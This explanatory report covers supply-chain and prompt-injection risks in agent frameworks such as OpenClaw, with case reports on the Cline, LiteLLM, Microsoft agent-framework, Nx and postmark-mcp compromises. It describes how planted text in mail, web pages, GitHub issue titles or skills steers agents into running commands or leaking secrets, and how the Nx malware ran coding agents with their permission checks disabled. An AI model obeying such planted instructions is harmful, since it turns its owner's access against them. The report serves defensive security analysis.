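# Supply-chain and hijacking risks in community-built autonomous agent frameworks

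## How community-built agents work, and where outside code and text enter

An agent framework is software that lets a language model plan steps and carry them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or a mail account. Volunteers and small teams wrote many of the popular ones, and they publish the source code and invite anyone to extend it. People install these frameworks on a laptop or a rented server, connect them to their chat, mail and calendar, and leave them running. Strangers write the add-ons an agent runs and most of the text it reads, and much of its usefulness comes from both. An attacker can therefore tamper with something the user chooses to install, or plant instructions in something the agent will read. Either way, the attacker gains some or all of the access the user gave the agent.

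OpenClaw is the best-known framework of this kind and the main example here. AutoGPT, an earlier framework from 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and fed each result back to the model. CrewAI lets developers set up several agents with different roles that pass work to one another. OpenHands is a programming agent that normally runs its commands inside a container. TechSpot also lists Hermes, a self-hosted alternative to OpenClaw, and the lighter clones zeroclaw and goclaw.

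### OpenClaw's history

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay, a program that connected WhatsApp to a model. It soon became Clawdbot, after an assistant called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic objected on trademark grounds, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later, according to OpenClaw's own history, so reports from those weeks use three names for the same program. When he announced the last change, he reported over 100,000 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) and two million visitors in one week. In the same post, he called prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem".

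In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the project would live in a foundation (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation, an American non-profit with a paid staff, took over in July. Its donors include the University of Michigan and OpenAI. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation.

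The number of people who use the software is hard to determine. The foundation counts 4.5 million new "claws" a week, but it does not define a claw, and a count of new ones does not show how many are abandoned. TechSpot describes a smaller, more committed group who use the agent for mundane jobs like watching an inbox or comparing flights. Both accounts could be right, but neither includes the number of machines an attacker could reach today.

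OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies it as version 2026.8.1 and reports 933 contributing developers and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). According to OpenClaw's release post, 569 of the developers were first-time contributors, and the release contained about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. The release took nearly seven weeks. These figures give an idea of how much newcomers' work the maintainers had to check, though they don't show that any bad code got in.

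### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The framework turns that text into action, and it does so in a loop.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a run starts when a message arrives. The framework builds a prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, text about the installed skills, some context files and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a structured request for a tool, such as a command to run or a page to open. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool request, and the framework then saves the transcript. By default, a timer stops a run after 48 hours.

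The model reads everything through the same channel. A web page the agent fetched appears in the same conversation as the owner's request, and the model has to work out from wording and labels which to obey. It often gets this right, but sometimes doesn't. The agent's loop makes mistakes more serious because each result helps determine the next action, so a sentence in an e-mail can lead the agent to run a command a few seconds later.

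### The parts around the loop

The central part of an OpenClaw installation is the gateway, a program that runs all the time. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it manages messaging channels including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The owner controls the gateway through a desktop app, a command line or a web page. Phones and other computers can join as paired devices and give the agent access to their camera, screen recording or location. The basic installation described in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* uses a key for a model provider, a WhatsApp account linked to the agent, and a machine that stays on.

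A skill is an add-on for an agent, made up of a folder of written instructions and often scripts the agent can run. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, mentions skills for organising files, managing e-mail, trading on financial markets and automating dating. A registry is a public site from which people install packages, extensions or skills. npm and PyPI are the registries for JavaScript and Python packages, and ClawHub is OpenClaw's registry for skills. OpenClaw also has plugins, which run inside the gateway process.

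An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. Many MCP servers are ordinary packages that the user downloads and runs locally, with the same access as a skill's scripts. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from MCP tools by where the code runs. It describes skills as running on the user's machine with the user's rights, and MCP tools as running on servers that somebody else administers. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out locally run MCP servers.

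For memory, OpenClaw writes session transcripts to disk, can index them for later recall, and places certain files from the owner's workspace in the prompt. Text that enters the system can therefore reach the model again days later. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes a related risk in long-running sessions, where an attacker can shift the conversation a little with each message until the model accepts something it would have refused if asked at the start. OpenClaw periodically condenses old conversation, which gives an attacker less time to do this.

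The agent can also control a real browser, where its reach depends on which accounts are open. OpenClaw's maintainers advise people who run a company agent to give it a dedicated browser profile and to keep personal accounts and password managers out of that profile. The gateway also needs login data for each chat service and keys for each model provider, and it stores many of these credentials in files in the user's home folder. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft threat model from February, rates the remaining risk of token theft as high because the software stored tokens unencrypted.

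### Three terms, and how one attack becomes another

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches users through software or add-ons they chose to install. Hijacking means making an agent use its user's access to pursue an outsider's aim. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

A supply-chain compromise and an agent hijacking can each happen without the other. A poisoned package can copy files off a disk with no model involved, and an e-mail can hijack an agent that has no add-ons. But in agents the two combine easily. If a skill's instructions contain a hidden order, installing the skill is the supply-chain compromise, the order is a prompt injection, and the agent that carries it out is hijacked. A hijacking can also lead to a supply-chain compromise, as when planted text on a web page leads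 an agent to install a malicious add-on. A software developer's agent may also have access to a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder release new versions of a package. Whoever hijacks that agent can send a poisoned release to everyone who depends on the package, some of whom also run agents.

OpenClaw's draft threat model traces three such chains. In one, a malicious skill gets past moderation and collects credentials. In another, an injected message leads to a command that gets past the approval check. In the last, the agent fetches a poisoned page, follows the instructions on it and sends private data to an outside address. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives an everyday version. Someone asks the agent to research a topic and write social media posts about it, one of the search results contains hidden instructions,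 and the agent publishes the owner's secrets in the posts. These are all scenarios, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. They show that the steps can be linked, but not how often attackers do this.

### The attack surfaces

The table describes a typical OpenClaw installation with a single owner. Most entries are based on the project's documentation from May to October 2026. The entries on registry checks and outgoing web requests come from the February draft, and the project has changed some of its checks since then.

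| Surface | Who can write to it | What rights it carries | What check normally applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | The owner, the authors of installed add-ons, and anyone whose planted text the model follows | Whatever the user's account can do: read and change files, start programs, use the network | None by default. Commands run without an approval prompt, and the sandbox is optional |
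| Browsing | Anyone whose words appear on a page the agent opens | The accounts open in that browser, and a way to send data out | Labels and a warning around fetched text; a block on requests to internal networks |
| Installing add-ons | Anyone with an account that the registry accepts | Skills have the agent's rights; plugins run inside the gateway | For skills, a minimum account age and pattern-based flags at ClawHub; for plugins, a code scan that blocks critical findings |
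| Incoming messages | Approved senders, and people whose words those senders quote or forward | The same tools the agent uses for its owner | A pairing code for unknown senders; a list of permitted groups, usually with a rule that someone must mention the agent |
| Memory | The agent, any program that can write to the owner's files, and indirectly everyone whose text the agent has saved | A place in the prompt of later runs | File permissions |
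| Control interface | Anyone with the gateway's token or password, or an approved device | Operator rights: settings, all sessions, commands on paired devices | Local connections only, a required login, and approval of new remote devices |

Several of these defaults are sensible. OpenClaw's *Security*, from October 2026, describes a gateway that accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer, and chat channels that mostly answer a stranger with a pairing code instead of processing the message. It also lists exceptions: container images listen on the network by default, and a few workplace chat channels trust every member of the workspace.

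The first row is the weak one. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that running commands without approval is "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The same page lists prompt injection among the findings that the maintainers close without action, unless it also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This position is defensible because injection is a weakness of language models in general, no patch to the gateway will remove it, and an assistant that asks permission for every command is much less useful. The maintainers advise owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage by other means. But the strongest of those means, the approval prompt and the sandbox, are off until the owner turns them on. Counting OpenClaw's published vulnerabilities is therefore a poor way to judge the risk, because the simplest form of hijacking will not be among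 them.

The maintainers do act when a manipulated model can change the rules that restrict it. OSV (2026), a public database of flaws in open-source software, records a case in which the gateway relied on an incomplete list of settings the agent must not change. A model under outside influence could therefore permanently alter settings that only the owner should control. Since version 2026.4.23, the gateway has allowed the agent to change only a short list of settings. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity because the model "is not a trusted principal". That premise is right, but it is hard to reconcile with a default that lets the same model run any command.

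Most of these entry points become riskier when people share an agent. Version 2.0 added shared sessions for teams and families, but the trust model still supports only one owner, or one group of people who trust each other, per gateway. Anyone who can message an agent can have it use its tools. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on that gateway, including other users' transcripts.

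### One harmless task, step by step

Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that people use the software to summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and book flights. Suppose an owner asks the agent on Telegram to summarise their unread mail and book a meeting with anyone who needs one. In the steps below, "text" marks a point where the model reads a stranger's words, and "code" marks a point where a stranger's program runs.

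1. The gateway checks that the sender is on the approved list and passes the request on. If the owner quotes somebody else's message, those words come too, since the default setting keeps quoted text even from people who are not on the list. (Text, if there is a quotation.)
2. The framework adds the installed skills to the prompt. Whoever published a skill wrote its instructions. (Text.)
3. The model requests the unread mail. The tool that fetches it may be a script from a skill, a plugin or a local MCP server. An MCP server also supplies the descriptions that tell the model what its tools do. (Code and text.)
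4. The mail comes back, attachments included. Anyone who knows the address can have written some of it. (Text.)
5. One message refers to an agenda on a web page, and the agent opens the page. Its scripts run inside the browser's own limits. (Text and code.)
6. The agent looks for a free hour in the calendar. Invitations from outside have titles and descriptions that their senders chose. (Text, and code if the calendar tool is an add-on.)
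7. The agent creates the event, sends the invitation and reports back on Telegram. Nothing new comes in at this point, but anything the model has read can affect who receives the invitation and what is in it.
8. The framework saves the transcript, and a later run may read it again. (Text, with a delay.)

The sender check covers only the first step. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* states that even if only the owner can message the agent, any mail, page or document it reads can contain hostile instructions. Step 4 is the most exposed, because an attacker only has to send one e-mail and the owner doesn't have to click on anything. OpenClaw puts labels around outside text and removes special markers that could make it look like part of the system's own instructions. The draft threat model still rates the remaining risk as high, because the language model may ignore the labels.

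Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes how a journalist attacked their own computer in February through a suspicious e-mail. The test shows that this route existed at the time, but a single test on a computer the journalist had set up can't establish how often such attacks succeed, and models have changed since.

The starter project in OpenClaw's 2.0 announcement is an agent that watches an inbox for school e-mails and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. Though simple for the user, it has the same exposure at step 4 as the longer task. The danger depends on which tools the agent has while it reads. The maintainers recommend passing untrusted mail to a separate reader agent that has no powerful tools and sends a summary to the main one. Owners have to set this up themselves, because OpenClaw's Gmail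 integration gives each message its own conversation but doesn't change the agent's permissions. Agents can also message one another by default, so owners must restrict what the reader can pass on, though even its summary can contain a planted instruction.

### A skill compared with a package and a browser extension

Installing a skill feels like adding an extension to a browser. In terms of access it is closer to installing a program.

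A browser extension works within limits that the browser enforces. It declares its permissions, and with broad ones it can read and change every page the user visits, which is enough to steal passwords or sessions. It normally can't open arbitrary files or start other programs. Google reviews extensions, partly by automated means, before they appear in the Chrome Web Store, and it also reviews updates. Bad extensions still get through. Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of them covertly sending out user data.

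An ordinary package from npm or PyPI has no such limits. Its code runs with the rights of the person or program that uses it, and it may include an install script, which runs automatically on installation. Both registries rely on automated scans, outside researchers and removal after a report, and nobody at either one reads a new package before it goes live. Developers have had years to build defences, such as lists that fix exact versions and tools that compare one release with the next.

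A skill's scripts, like a package's code, run on the user's machine with the user's rights. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker therefore doesn't need to find a flaw and break in, because the user has already granted the access. A skill also contains instructions addressed to the model, which neither of the others has. These instructions do harm separately from the scripts, and a scanner that looks only for dangerous code will pass a skill whose danger lies in plain English. Skills can also change while an agent is running. OpenClaw can watch the skill folders and load an edited instruction file at the agent's next turn, which is why its maintainers tell owners to treat those folders as trusted code.

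Skill registries did little review at first. The two in Liu and colleagues' study, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mainly index public code repositories, and neither vets what it lists. ClawHub did more, but in February 2026 its automatic flags were based only on a skill's name, summary, other metadata and file paths, not its code. The maintainers rated that filter "Low - Easily bypassed". At the time, they were adding scans by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and researchers had already begun to find malicious skills on ClawHub.

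## Case reports: compromised packages on npm and PyPI

Skills are a new kind of add-on, but the scripts inside them, like agent frameworks and MCP servers, rely on ordinary packages from npm and PyPI. An attacker who gets one malicious release onto either registry can reach thousands of machines, including those that run agents, without sending any text to a model. Between August 2025 and November 2026, attackers repeatedly compromised packages that agents use or that developers build agents with. Public reports on these cases are often precise to the minute and describe well how the attacks unfolded, but they are much weaker on how many people were harmed.

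### How a release reaches a user's machine

Maintainers usually publish through a build pipeline, an automated system that tests new code, packages it into a release and uploads it to the registry using a publishing token. The registry checks that the token is valid, but not that the release matches the project's public source code. Someone who steals the token can therefore upload code that never appears in the public repository, where other developers might notice it.

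An installer such as pip or npm reads the version range a project declares, which may allow any version, any version from 1.80 upwards, or only 1.80.0. It normally installs the newest version in that range, so if the range is loose and an attacker uploads a compromised release, the next installation fetches it. A lock file prevents this by recording exact versions and checksums from an earlier installation, but it protects only its own project, and only until someone regenerates it.

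Packages also depend on other packages. If someone installs an MCP server that needs a library for calling language models, the installer also fetches that library and its dependencies, even if the user has never heard of them.

An install script is only one way to run malicious code from a package. Code hidden among the package's ordinary files runs when a program loads them. Python also processes start-up files every time it launches, so a malicious one runs even in projects that never use the package it came with. Blocking install scripts is a common precaution, but it stops neither of these methods. In July 2026, attackers poisoned npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages, with code that ran when the packages were loaded (Microsoft, 2026).

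### Cline's command-line tool, February 2026

Cline is an open-source programming agent with a command-line version on npm and extensions for code editors. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a bot to their GitHub repository to sort new issues (bug reports and requests). The bot ran Claude inside the build pipeline and let it execute commands there. Any GitHub user could trigger the bot by posting an issue, and the bot copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

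Security researcher Adnan Khan, who published *Clinejection* (2026) as adnanthekhan, noticed the flaw within days. In every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out an instruction planted in an issue title. The bot's job held no publishing tokens, but it shared stored files with a nightly release job that did, and an attacker could use those files to get from one job to the other. Khan tested only the planted instruction and inferred the rest of the attack from how the pipeline worked. The nightly tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

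Khan reported all this on 1 January, tried to reach the company three more times and got no substantive answer. On 9 February Khan published the findings, and Cline removed the bot the same day. The next day an anonymous e-mailer told Khan that they had working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

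At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the release differed from a legitimate one only in its install script, which also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, so the exposure lasted about eight hours. The maintainers then revoked the right token and moved npm releases to trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a named build process. They had already stopped the release jobs from using shared stored files.

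The Hacker News (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The damage seems to have been slight, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the script didn't start its gateway, so there was no running agent for an outsider to take over. The advisory rates the severity as low, but that rating reflects the payload the attacker chose, and the attacker could have used the same token to send credential-stealing malware to the same people.

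The link between the bot and the stolen token is likely but unproven. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces of Khan's published testing tool, so someone had apparently entered the pipeline before the disclosure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack to a bug hunter who came across Khan's test before Khan published it. The Hacker News treats the whole chain as established, but Khan is more careful, calling the bot the most obvious way in and the publisher "presumably" the person who exploited it. The official advisory mentions a compromised token but doesn't explain how anyone got it.

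### LiteLLM and the Trivy chain, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and server that lets programs call many model providers in one format. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it, and the machines that run it usually hold keys for several providers. Attackers compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, which scans software for known security flaws.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a series of attacks by a group called TeamPCP. On 19 March, the group used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside build pipelines. Pipelines that used those labels received the attackers' code, which collected whatever secrets it could find. Over the next three days, the group used stolen npm tokens to spread a worm through dozens of packages. The group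 then compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March, LiteLLM on 24 March, and Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on 27 March.

LiteLLM's pipeline was an easy target for the poisoned Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning its version and ran every step in one shared environment, where the publishing tokens were stored as permanent secrets. The scanner could therefore read all of these tokens, although it needed none of them. The attackers used a stolen token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process and leaving the public source code clean.

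LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained the same credential-stealing malware. It gathered cloud keys, passwords, access keys for other machines and configuration files, encrypted them and sent them out. It then installed a program that stayed on the machine and fetched more code, and it tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. The malware ran in 1.82.7 only if a program loaded LiteLLM's server component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started.

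The repair took about a week. Dholakia and Jaff describe replacing the affected credentials, pinning the versions of pipeline components, pausing releases and hiring Google's Mandiant team to investigate. On 30 March, a rebuilt pipeline with separate environments produced a clean version, 1.83.0. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who ran the official container image were unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still receive it through an agent framework or an MCP server.

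### Working out the LiteLLM exposure

The best-known figures come from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which used PyPI's public download records to count 46,996 downloads of the two compromised versions of LiteLLM "in 46 minutes". Willison (2026) repeated both numbers the same day in a link post also called *LiteLLM Hack*. LiteLLM puts the duration at about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later.

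PyPI's *Incident Report* is the most authoritative source on how long the malware was available, since PyPI imposed the quarantine. It puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour and 19 minutes passing before the first report and the rest before PyPI acted on it. The quarantine therefore began at 13:11 UTC if the exposure is counted from the first upload, or 13:24 UTC if it is counted from the second. The 46-minute figure is also too short because it requires a quarantine at 11:25, but Integrity360 places FutureSearch's discovery of the malware at 11:48.

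The correction also changes the download count. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads over the full period. The widely quoted figure of 46,996 is a reasonable count for the incorrect period, but it is only about two fifths of the total.

PyPI also estimated how many installations were taking the newest version. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The 119,000 downloads of a bad version over 152 minutes average about 780 a minute, which is 46% of the usual rate. PyPI rounds this to between 40% and 50%. FutureSearch's figures give a higher rate of about 1,020 a minute. The time of day could explain the difference, or the two counts may include slightly different things.

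FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on LiteLLM and sorted them by the versions they would accept:

| Declared version range | Packages | Share | Allowed a bad version |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Any version | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| A maximum above the bad versions | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| A maximum below the bad versions | 74 | 3% | No |
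| One exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. This is a share of packages rather than installations, so it can include packages that exposed nobody because nobody installed them during those two and a half hours. Library developers have a good reason to declare loose version ranges, because two libraries that require different exact versions of a dependency can't be installed together. Lock files in the finished application are meant to make up for this, which helps explain why PyPI's estimate of 40% to 50% is so much lower. However, FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, which understates the exposure by leaving out every package that reached LiteLLM through another one.

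None of these numbers is a count of victims. An automated pipeline may download the same release dozens of times in an hour and throw each copy away. Security companies and mirror sites also download packages to inspect or copy them. One download can supply many machines if a company caches the package or builds it into a container image. A download harms someone only if the malicious code runs, the machine holds something worth stealing, the data reaches the attackers, and somebody uses it. In FutureSearch's sample, 31% of the downloads were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing on machines that never loaded the server component. FutureSearch equates the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 by pip with 23,142 infected environments, which is too strong a claim, although most of those copies probably did run.

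The same problem arose again on a larger scale in August, when researchers examined a leaked collection of stolen data. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated the exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK warns that these figures are "reconstructed exposure", not proof of successful attacks. In an update to the article, another company, SOCRadar, concludes that most of the organisations were affected earlier, probably through Trivy.

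The figure of 434,000 pipelines may be a count of files that was misreported as a count of pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive, found by the company Hudson Rock, that held 433,909 files. Only 118,829 of them were data taken from build machines, and one pipeline can produce many such files. Corgea (2026) cites a count from StepSecurity that is easier to interpret. StepSecurity found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, collected between 19 and 24 March across the whole campaign, not LiteLLM alone.

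The theft was real, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months later. Removing a package from PyPI takes minutes, but every affected organisation has to find and replace its own credentials.

Australian police have since arrested two people over the TeamPCP attacks. In eSecurity Planet's *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, Nick Ascoli of Flare, a company that passed evidence to the police, describes TeamPCP as a loose-knit group and says it is too early to call it finished.

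### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents, published on PyPI as agent-framework. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two compromised versions of it. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), by Benjamin Read and two colleagues at the security company Wiz, puts the first upload at 20:35 UTC and the second at about 21:08, and reports that both were gone by about 21:30. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays an end time of 21:20, which would make the exposure 45 minutes instead of about 55.

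Nobody outside Microsoft has established the cause. The project's repository had no matching release, and the bad version came in only one file format, although Microsoft normally publishes two. For these reasons, Read suspects that the attacker bypassed the usual release process and uploaded the files directly. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) traces both uploads to Microsoft's official publisher account. The attacker uploaded the second after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not ended the attacker's access. By 22 November, Microsoft had not publicly explained how the attacker got in. It had told The Register, a technology news site, that it had made some repositories private while it investigated.

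As in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the code ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud passwords, build credentials and keys for model providers such as OpenAI. It also tried to obtain new credentials. Many cloud systems give a running program short-lived tokens on request, and malicious code inside the program can make the same request. However, KBY Technologies reports StepSecurity's caution that nobody had confirmed that any token had been issued, and JFrog's finding that one of the requests was malformed and would have failed.

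Unlike the other cases, this one has an upper limit on what the attacker received. The attacker sent the stolen data to a free service for testing web requests, which stores a limited number of them. Read and colleagues confirmed that it captured at most 50. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly four a minute, so 45 to 55 minutes would average about 180 to 220 downloads across all versions. The estimate is crude because downloads vary by hour and only some installers would have picked the newest version, but it is consistent with a limit of 50. The consequences may still be serious for the people behind those requests, since a single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

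Two weeks after the attack, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft recommended rebuilding affected environments and renewing any credentials that might have leaked. Uninstalling the package is not enough because, according to JFrog as cited by KBY Technologies, the usual way of uninstalling starts Python, which runs the credential-stealing malware again.

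### Nx, the Shai-Hulud worms and postmark-mcp

Attackers had already used agents in an npm attack in August 2025. They stole a publishing token through a pipeline job that gave too many rights to changes proposed by strangers, then published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. An install script collected passwords and keys and posted them in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q on the command line, it also ran that agent with its permission checks turned off and prompted it to search the disk for valuable files. npm removed the versions after about five hours, GitHub took down the repositories that held the stolen data, and the Nx team replaced its tokens and adopted trusted publishing.

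The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm the following month. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November ran earlier in the installation process. Such a worm keeps growing as long as the tokens stolen from each infected machine lead, on average, to more than one new infection. Registries can slow it by removing packages, but it stops only when developers have replaced the stolen tokens or no longer keep such tokens on their machines.

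In May 2026 attackers used the method again. LiteLLM cites Aikido Security's discovery of "Mini Shai-Hulud", an attack in which they published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the official Python library for the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the library. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* attributes the waves of September, November and spring to TeamPCP with high confidence. This attribution rests largely on a shared method, which other groups could have copied by May.

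postmark-mcp needed neither a stolen token nor a worm. It was an MCP server on npm that let agents send mail through Postmark, an e-mail delivery service, although Postmark had nothing to do with it. Koi Security, which exposed it in September 2025, found that fifteen versions had worked as promised. The sixteenth sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi's estimate of some 300 affected organisations was an extrapolation from that number, so it has all the weaknesses of the LiteLLM figures. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until their users removed them.

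Neither the agent nor its user had any obvious way to notice the compromise. The agent asked the tool to send a message, the message arrived, and the tool reported success. Checking the package before first installing it would not have helped, because it was still harmless then.

### Later cases in 2026

Attackers have also moved from packages to the repositories where agents work. In May 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to upload malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft package on PyPI. StepSecurity reports that on 5 June the same contributor account added files to durabletask's GitHub repository that ran code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or a code editor, even if the developer installed nothing. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within two minutes. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* names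 Claude Code and Gemini CLI among these tools. Read and colleagues mention the stolen durabletask token in their account of agent-framework, but had found no link between the two attacks.

The AsyncAPI case from July shows a limit of trusted publishing. According to Microsoft, a badly configured job ran code from a stranger's proposed change and exposed a bot's access token. The attackers used the token to place their code where the project's release process would pick it up, and that process published the bad packages with its own valid, short-lived credentials. This meant there was no stolen npm token to revoke, and a user who checked the release's origin would have found the correct one.

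Around the end of March 2026, attackers used a long-lived npm token to publish a malicious version of axios, a very widely used JavaScript library for web requests. It is still unknown how they obtained the token. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that TeamPCP had been collecting exactly this kind of token, but that some of the techniques looked different from TeamPCP's. TeamPCP also moved into code editors. Pluto Security counts about 6,000 developer machines that ran malicious code from an Nx editor extension in May.

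### How the cases came to light

A mistake by the attackers exposed the LiteLLM compromise. The start-up file in version 1.82.8 launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until a computer at FutureSearch crashed. The package had arrived there through an MCP server running in a code editor. Version 1.82.7 did not have this fault. Although it was uploaded to PyPI 13 minutes earlier, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added it to the warning only in an update at 12:30 UTC. If the attackers had published only 1.82.7, it would probably have stayed on PyPI longer.

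Publicity can also defeat an attack. The Cline release installed a well-known program on users' computers, where they could see it. If Khan is right about the failed jobs, the earlier intrusion into Cline's pipeline changed nothing that users could see, and the company did not react for at least six days. The agent-framework releases were removed within an hour, partly because researchers now examine new uploads to popular packages almost as soon as they appear. PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, depends on their help.

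Publicly reported compromises tend to involve popular packages, code that is easy to notice, or an attacker who wanted attention. An attacker who steals one key through a little-used package and waits three months to use it leaves much less evidence. A list of incidents therefore can't show how many such thefts occurred, and it can't give a rate because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many compromised releases are still in use. A rising number of reports is also hard to interpret, since both attacks and the effort to find them have grown.

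A good case report can establish that a particular attack path works outside a laboratory, and one case is enough to do so. The LiteLLM reports prove that a security scanner with access to publishing tokens can lead to a poisoned release five days later. The technical findings are also fairly easy to check, because several companies examined the same files independently. Their totals deserve more suspicion, because many of these companies sell protection against supply-chain attacks and large numbers get repeated. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated a blog headline that misreported Cline's 4,000 downloads as 4,000 computers.

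### Where an agent's weakness mattered

Most of these attacks would have worked against software that has nothing to do with AI. TeamPCP took LiteLLM's token from a badly separated build pipeline, so a language model that never obeyed planted instructions would not have prevented the compromised release. The Mini Shai-Hulud and AsyncAPI attacks also did not depend on a model misreading anything, and nothing published about axios or agent-framework suggests that a model was involved.

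Agent software is an unusually valuable target because it holds keys to many other services, and CloudSEK expects attackers to target it for that reason. The agent-framework credential stealer supports this view, since it looked specifically for model-provider keys. The LiteLLM compromise is weaker evidence. By CloudSEK's account, TeamPCP never targeted the project directly, and LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the compromised scanner automatically.

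In the Nx attack, malicious code already running on victims' machines used their agents to help search for files, though it could have looked for the same files without them. The files planted in durabletask's repository exploited coding tools that trust a project's settings as soon as somebody opens it, a weakness in the tools that exists regardless of what the model does. With postmark-mcp, the weakness was the user's trust in a stranger's add-on, made worse because an agent sends mail without anyone watching each message.

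Cline is the one case here in which prompt injection probably enabled a poisoned release. Even there, the model's mistake became dangerous because of ordinary errors: the bot had far more rights than sorting issues requires, the release job trusted shared files, and Cline failed to revoke a token. AsyncAPI made a similar error with no model involved when it let a stranger's input run in a privileged job. Cline's bot lowered the skill an attacker needed, since the input could be a sentence in English. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reported in June that a similar arrangement, Anthropic's standard component for running Claude Code in GitHub pipelines, could expose secrets when the agent read issues, comments or proposed changes from outsiders.

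## Case reports: hijacked browser and editor extensions

Browser and code editor extensions are distributed much like packages, through a public registry and a publisher's account. A package usually changes when somebody runs an installer, but browsers update extensions automatically, so whoever controls an extension can send new code to most of its users within a day or so. Some extensions are agents that operate the browser, and an ordinary extension installed alongside one may be able to give it instructions.

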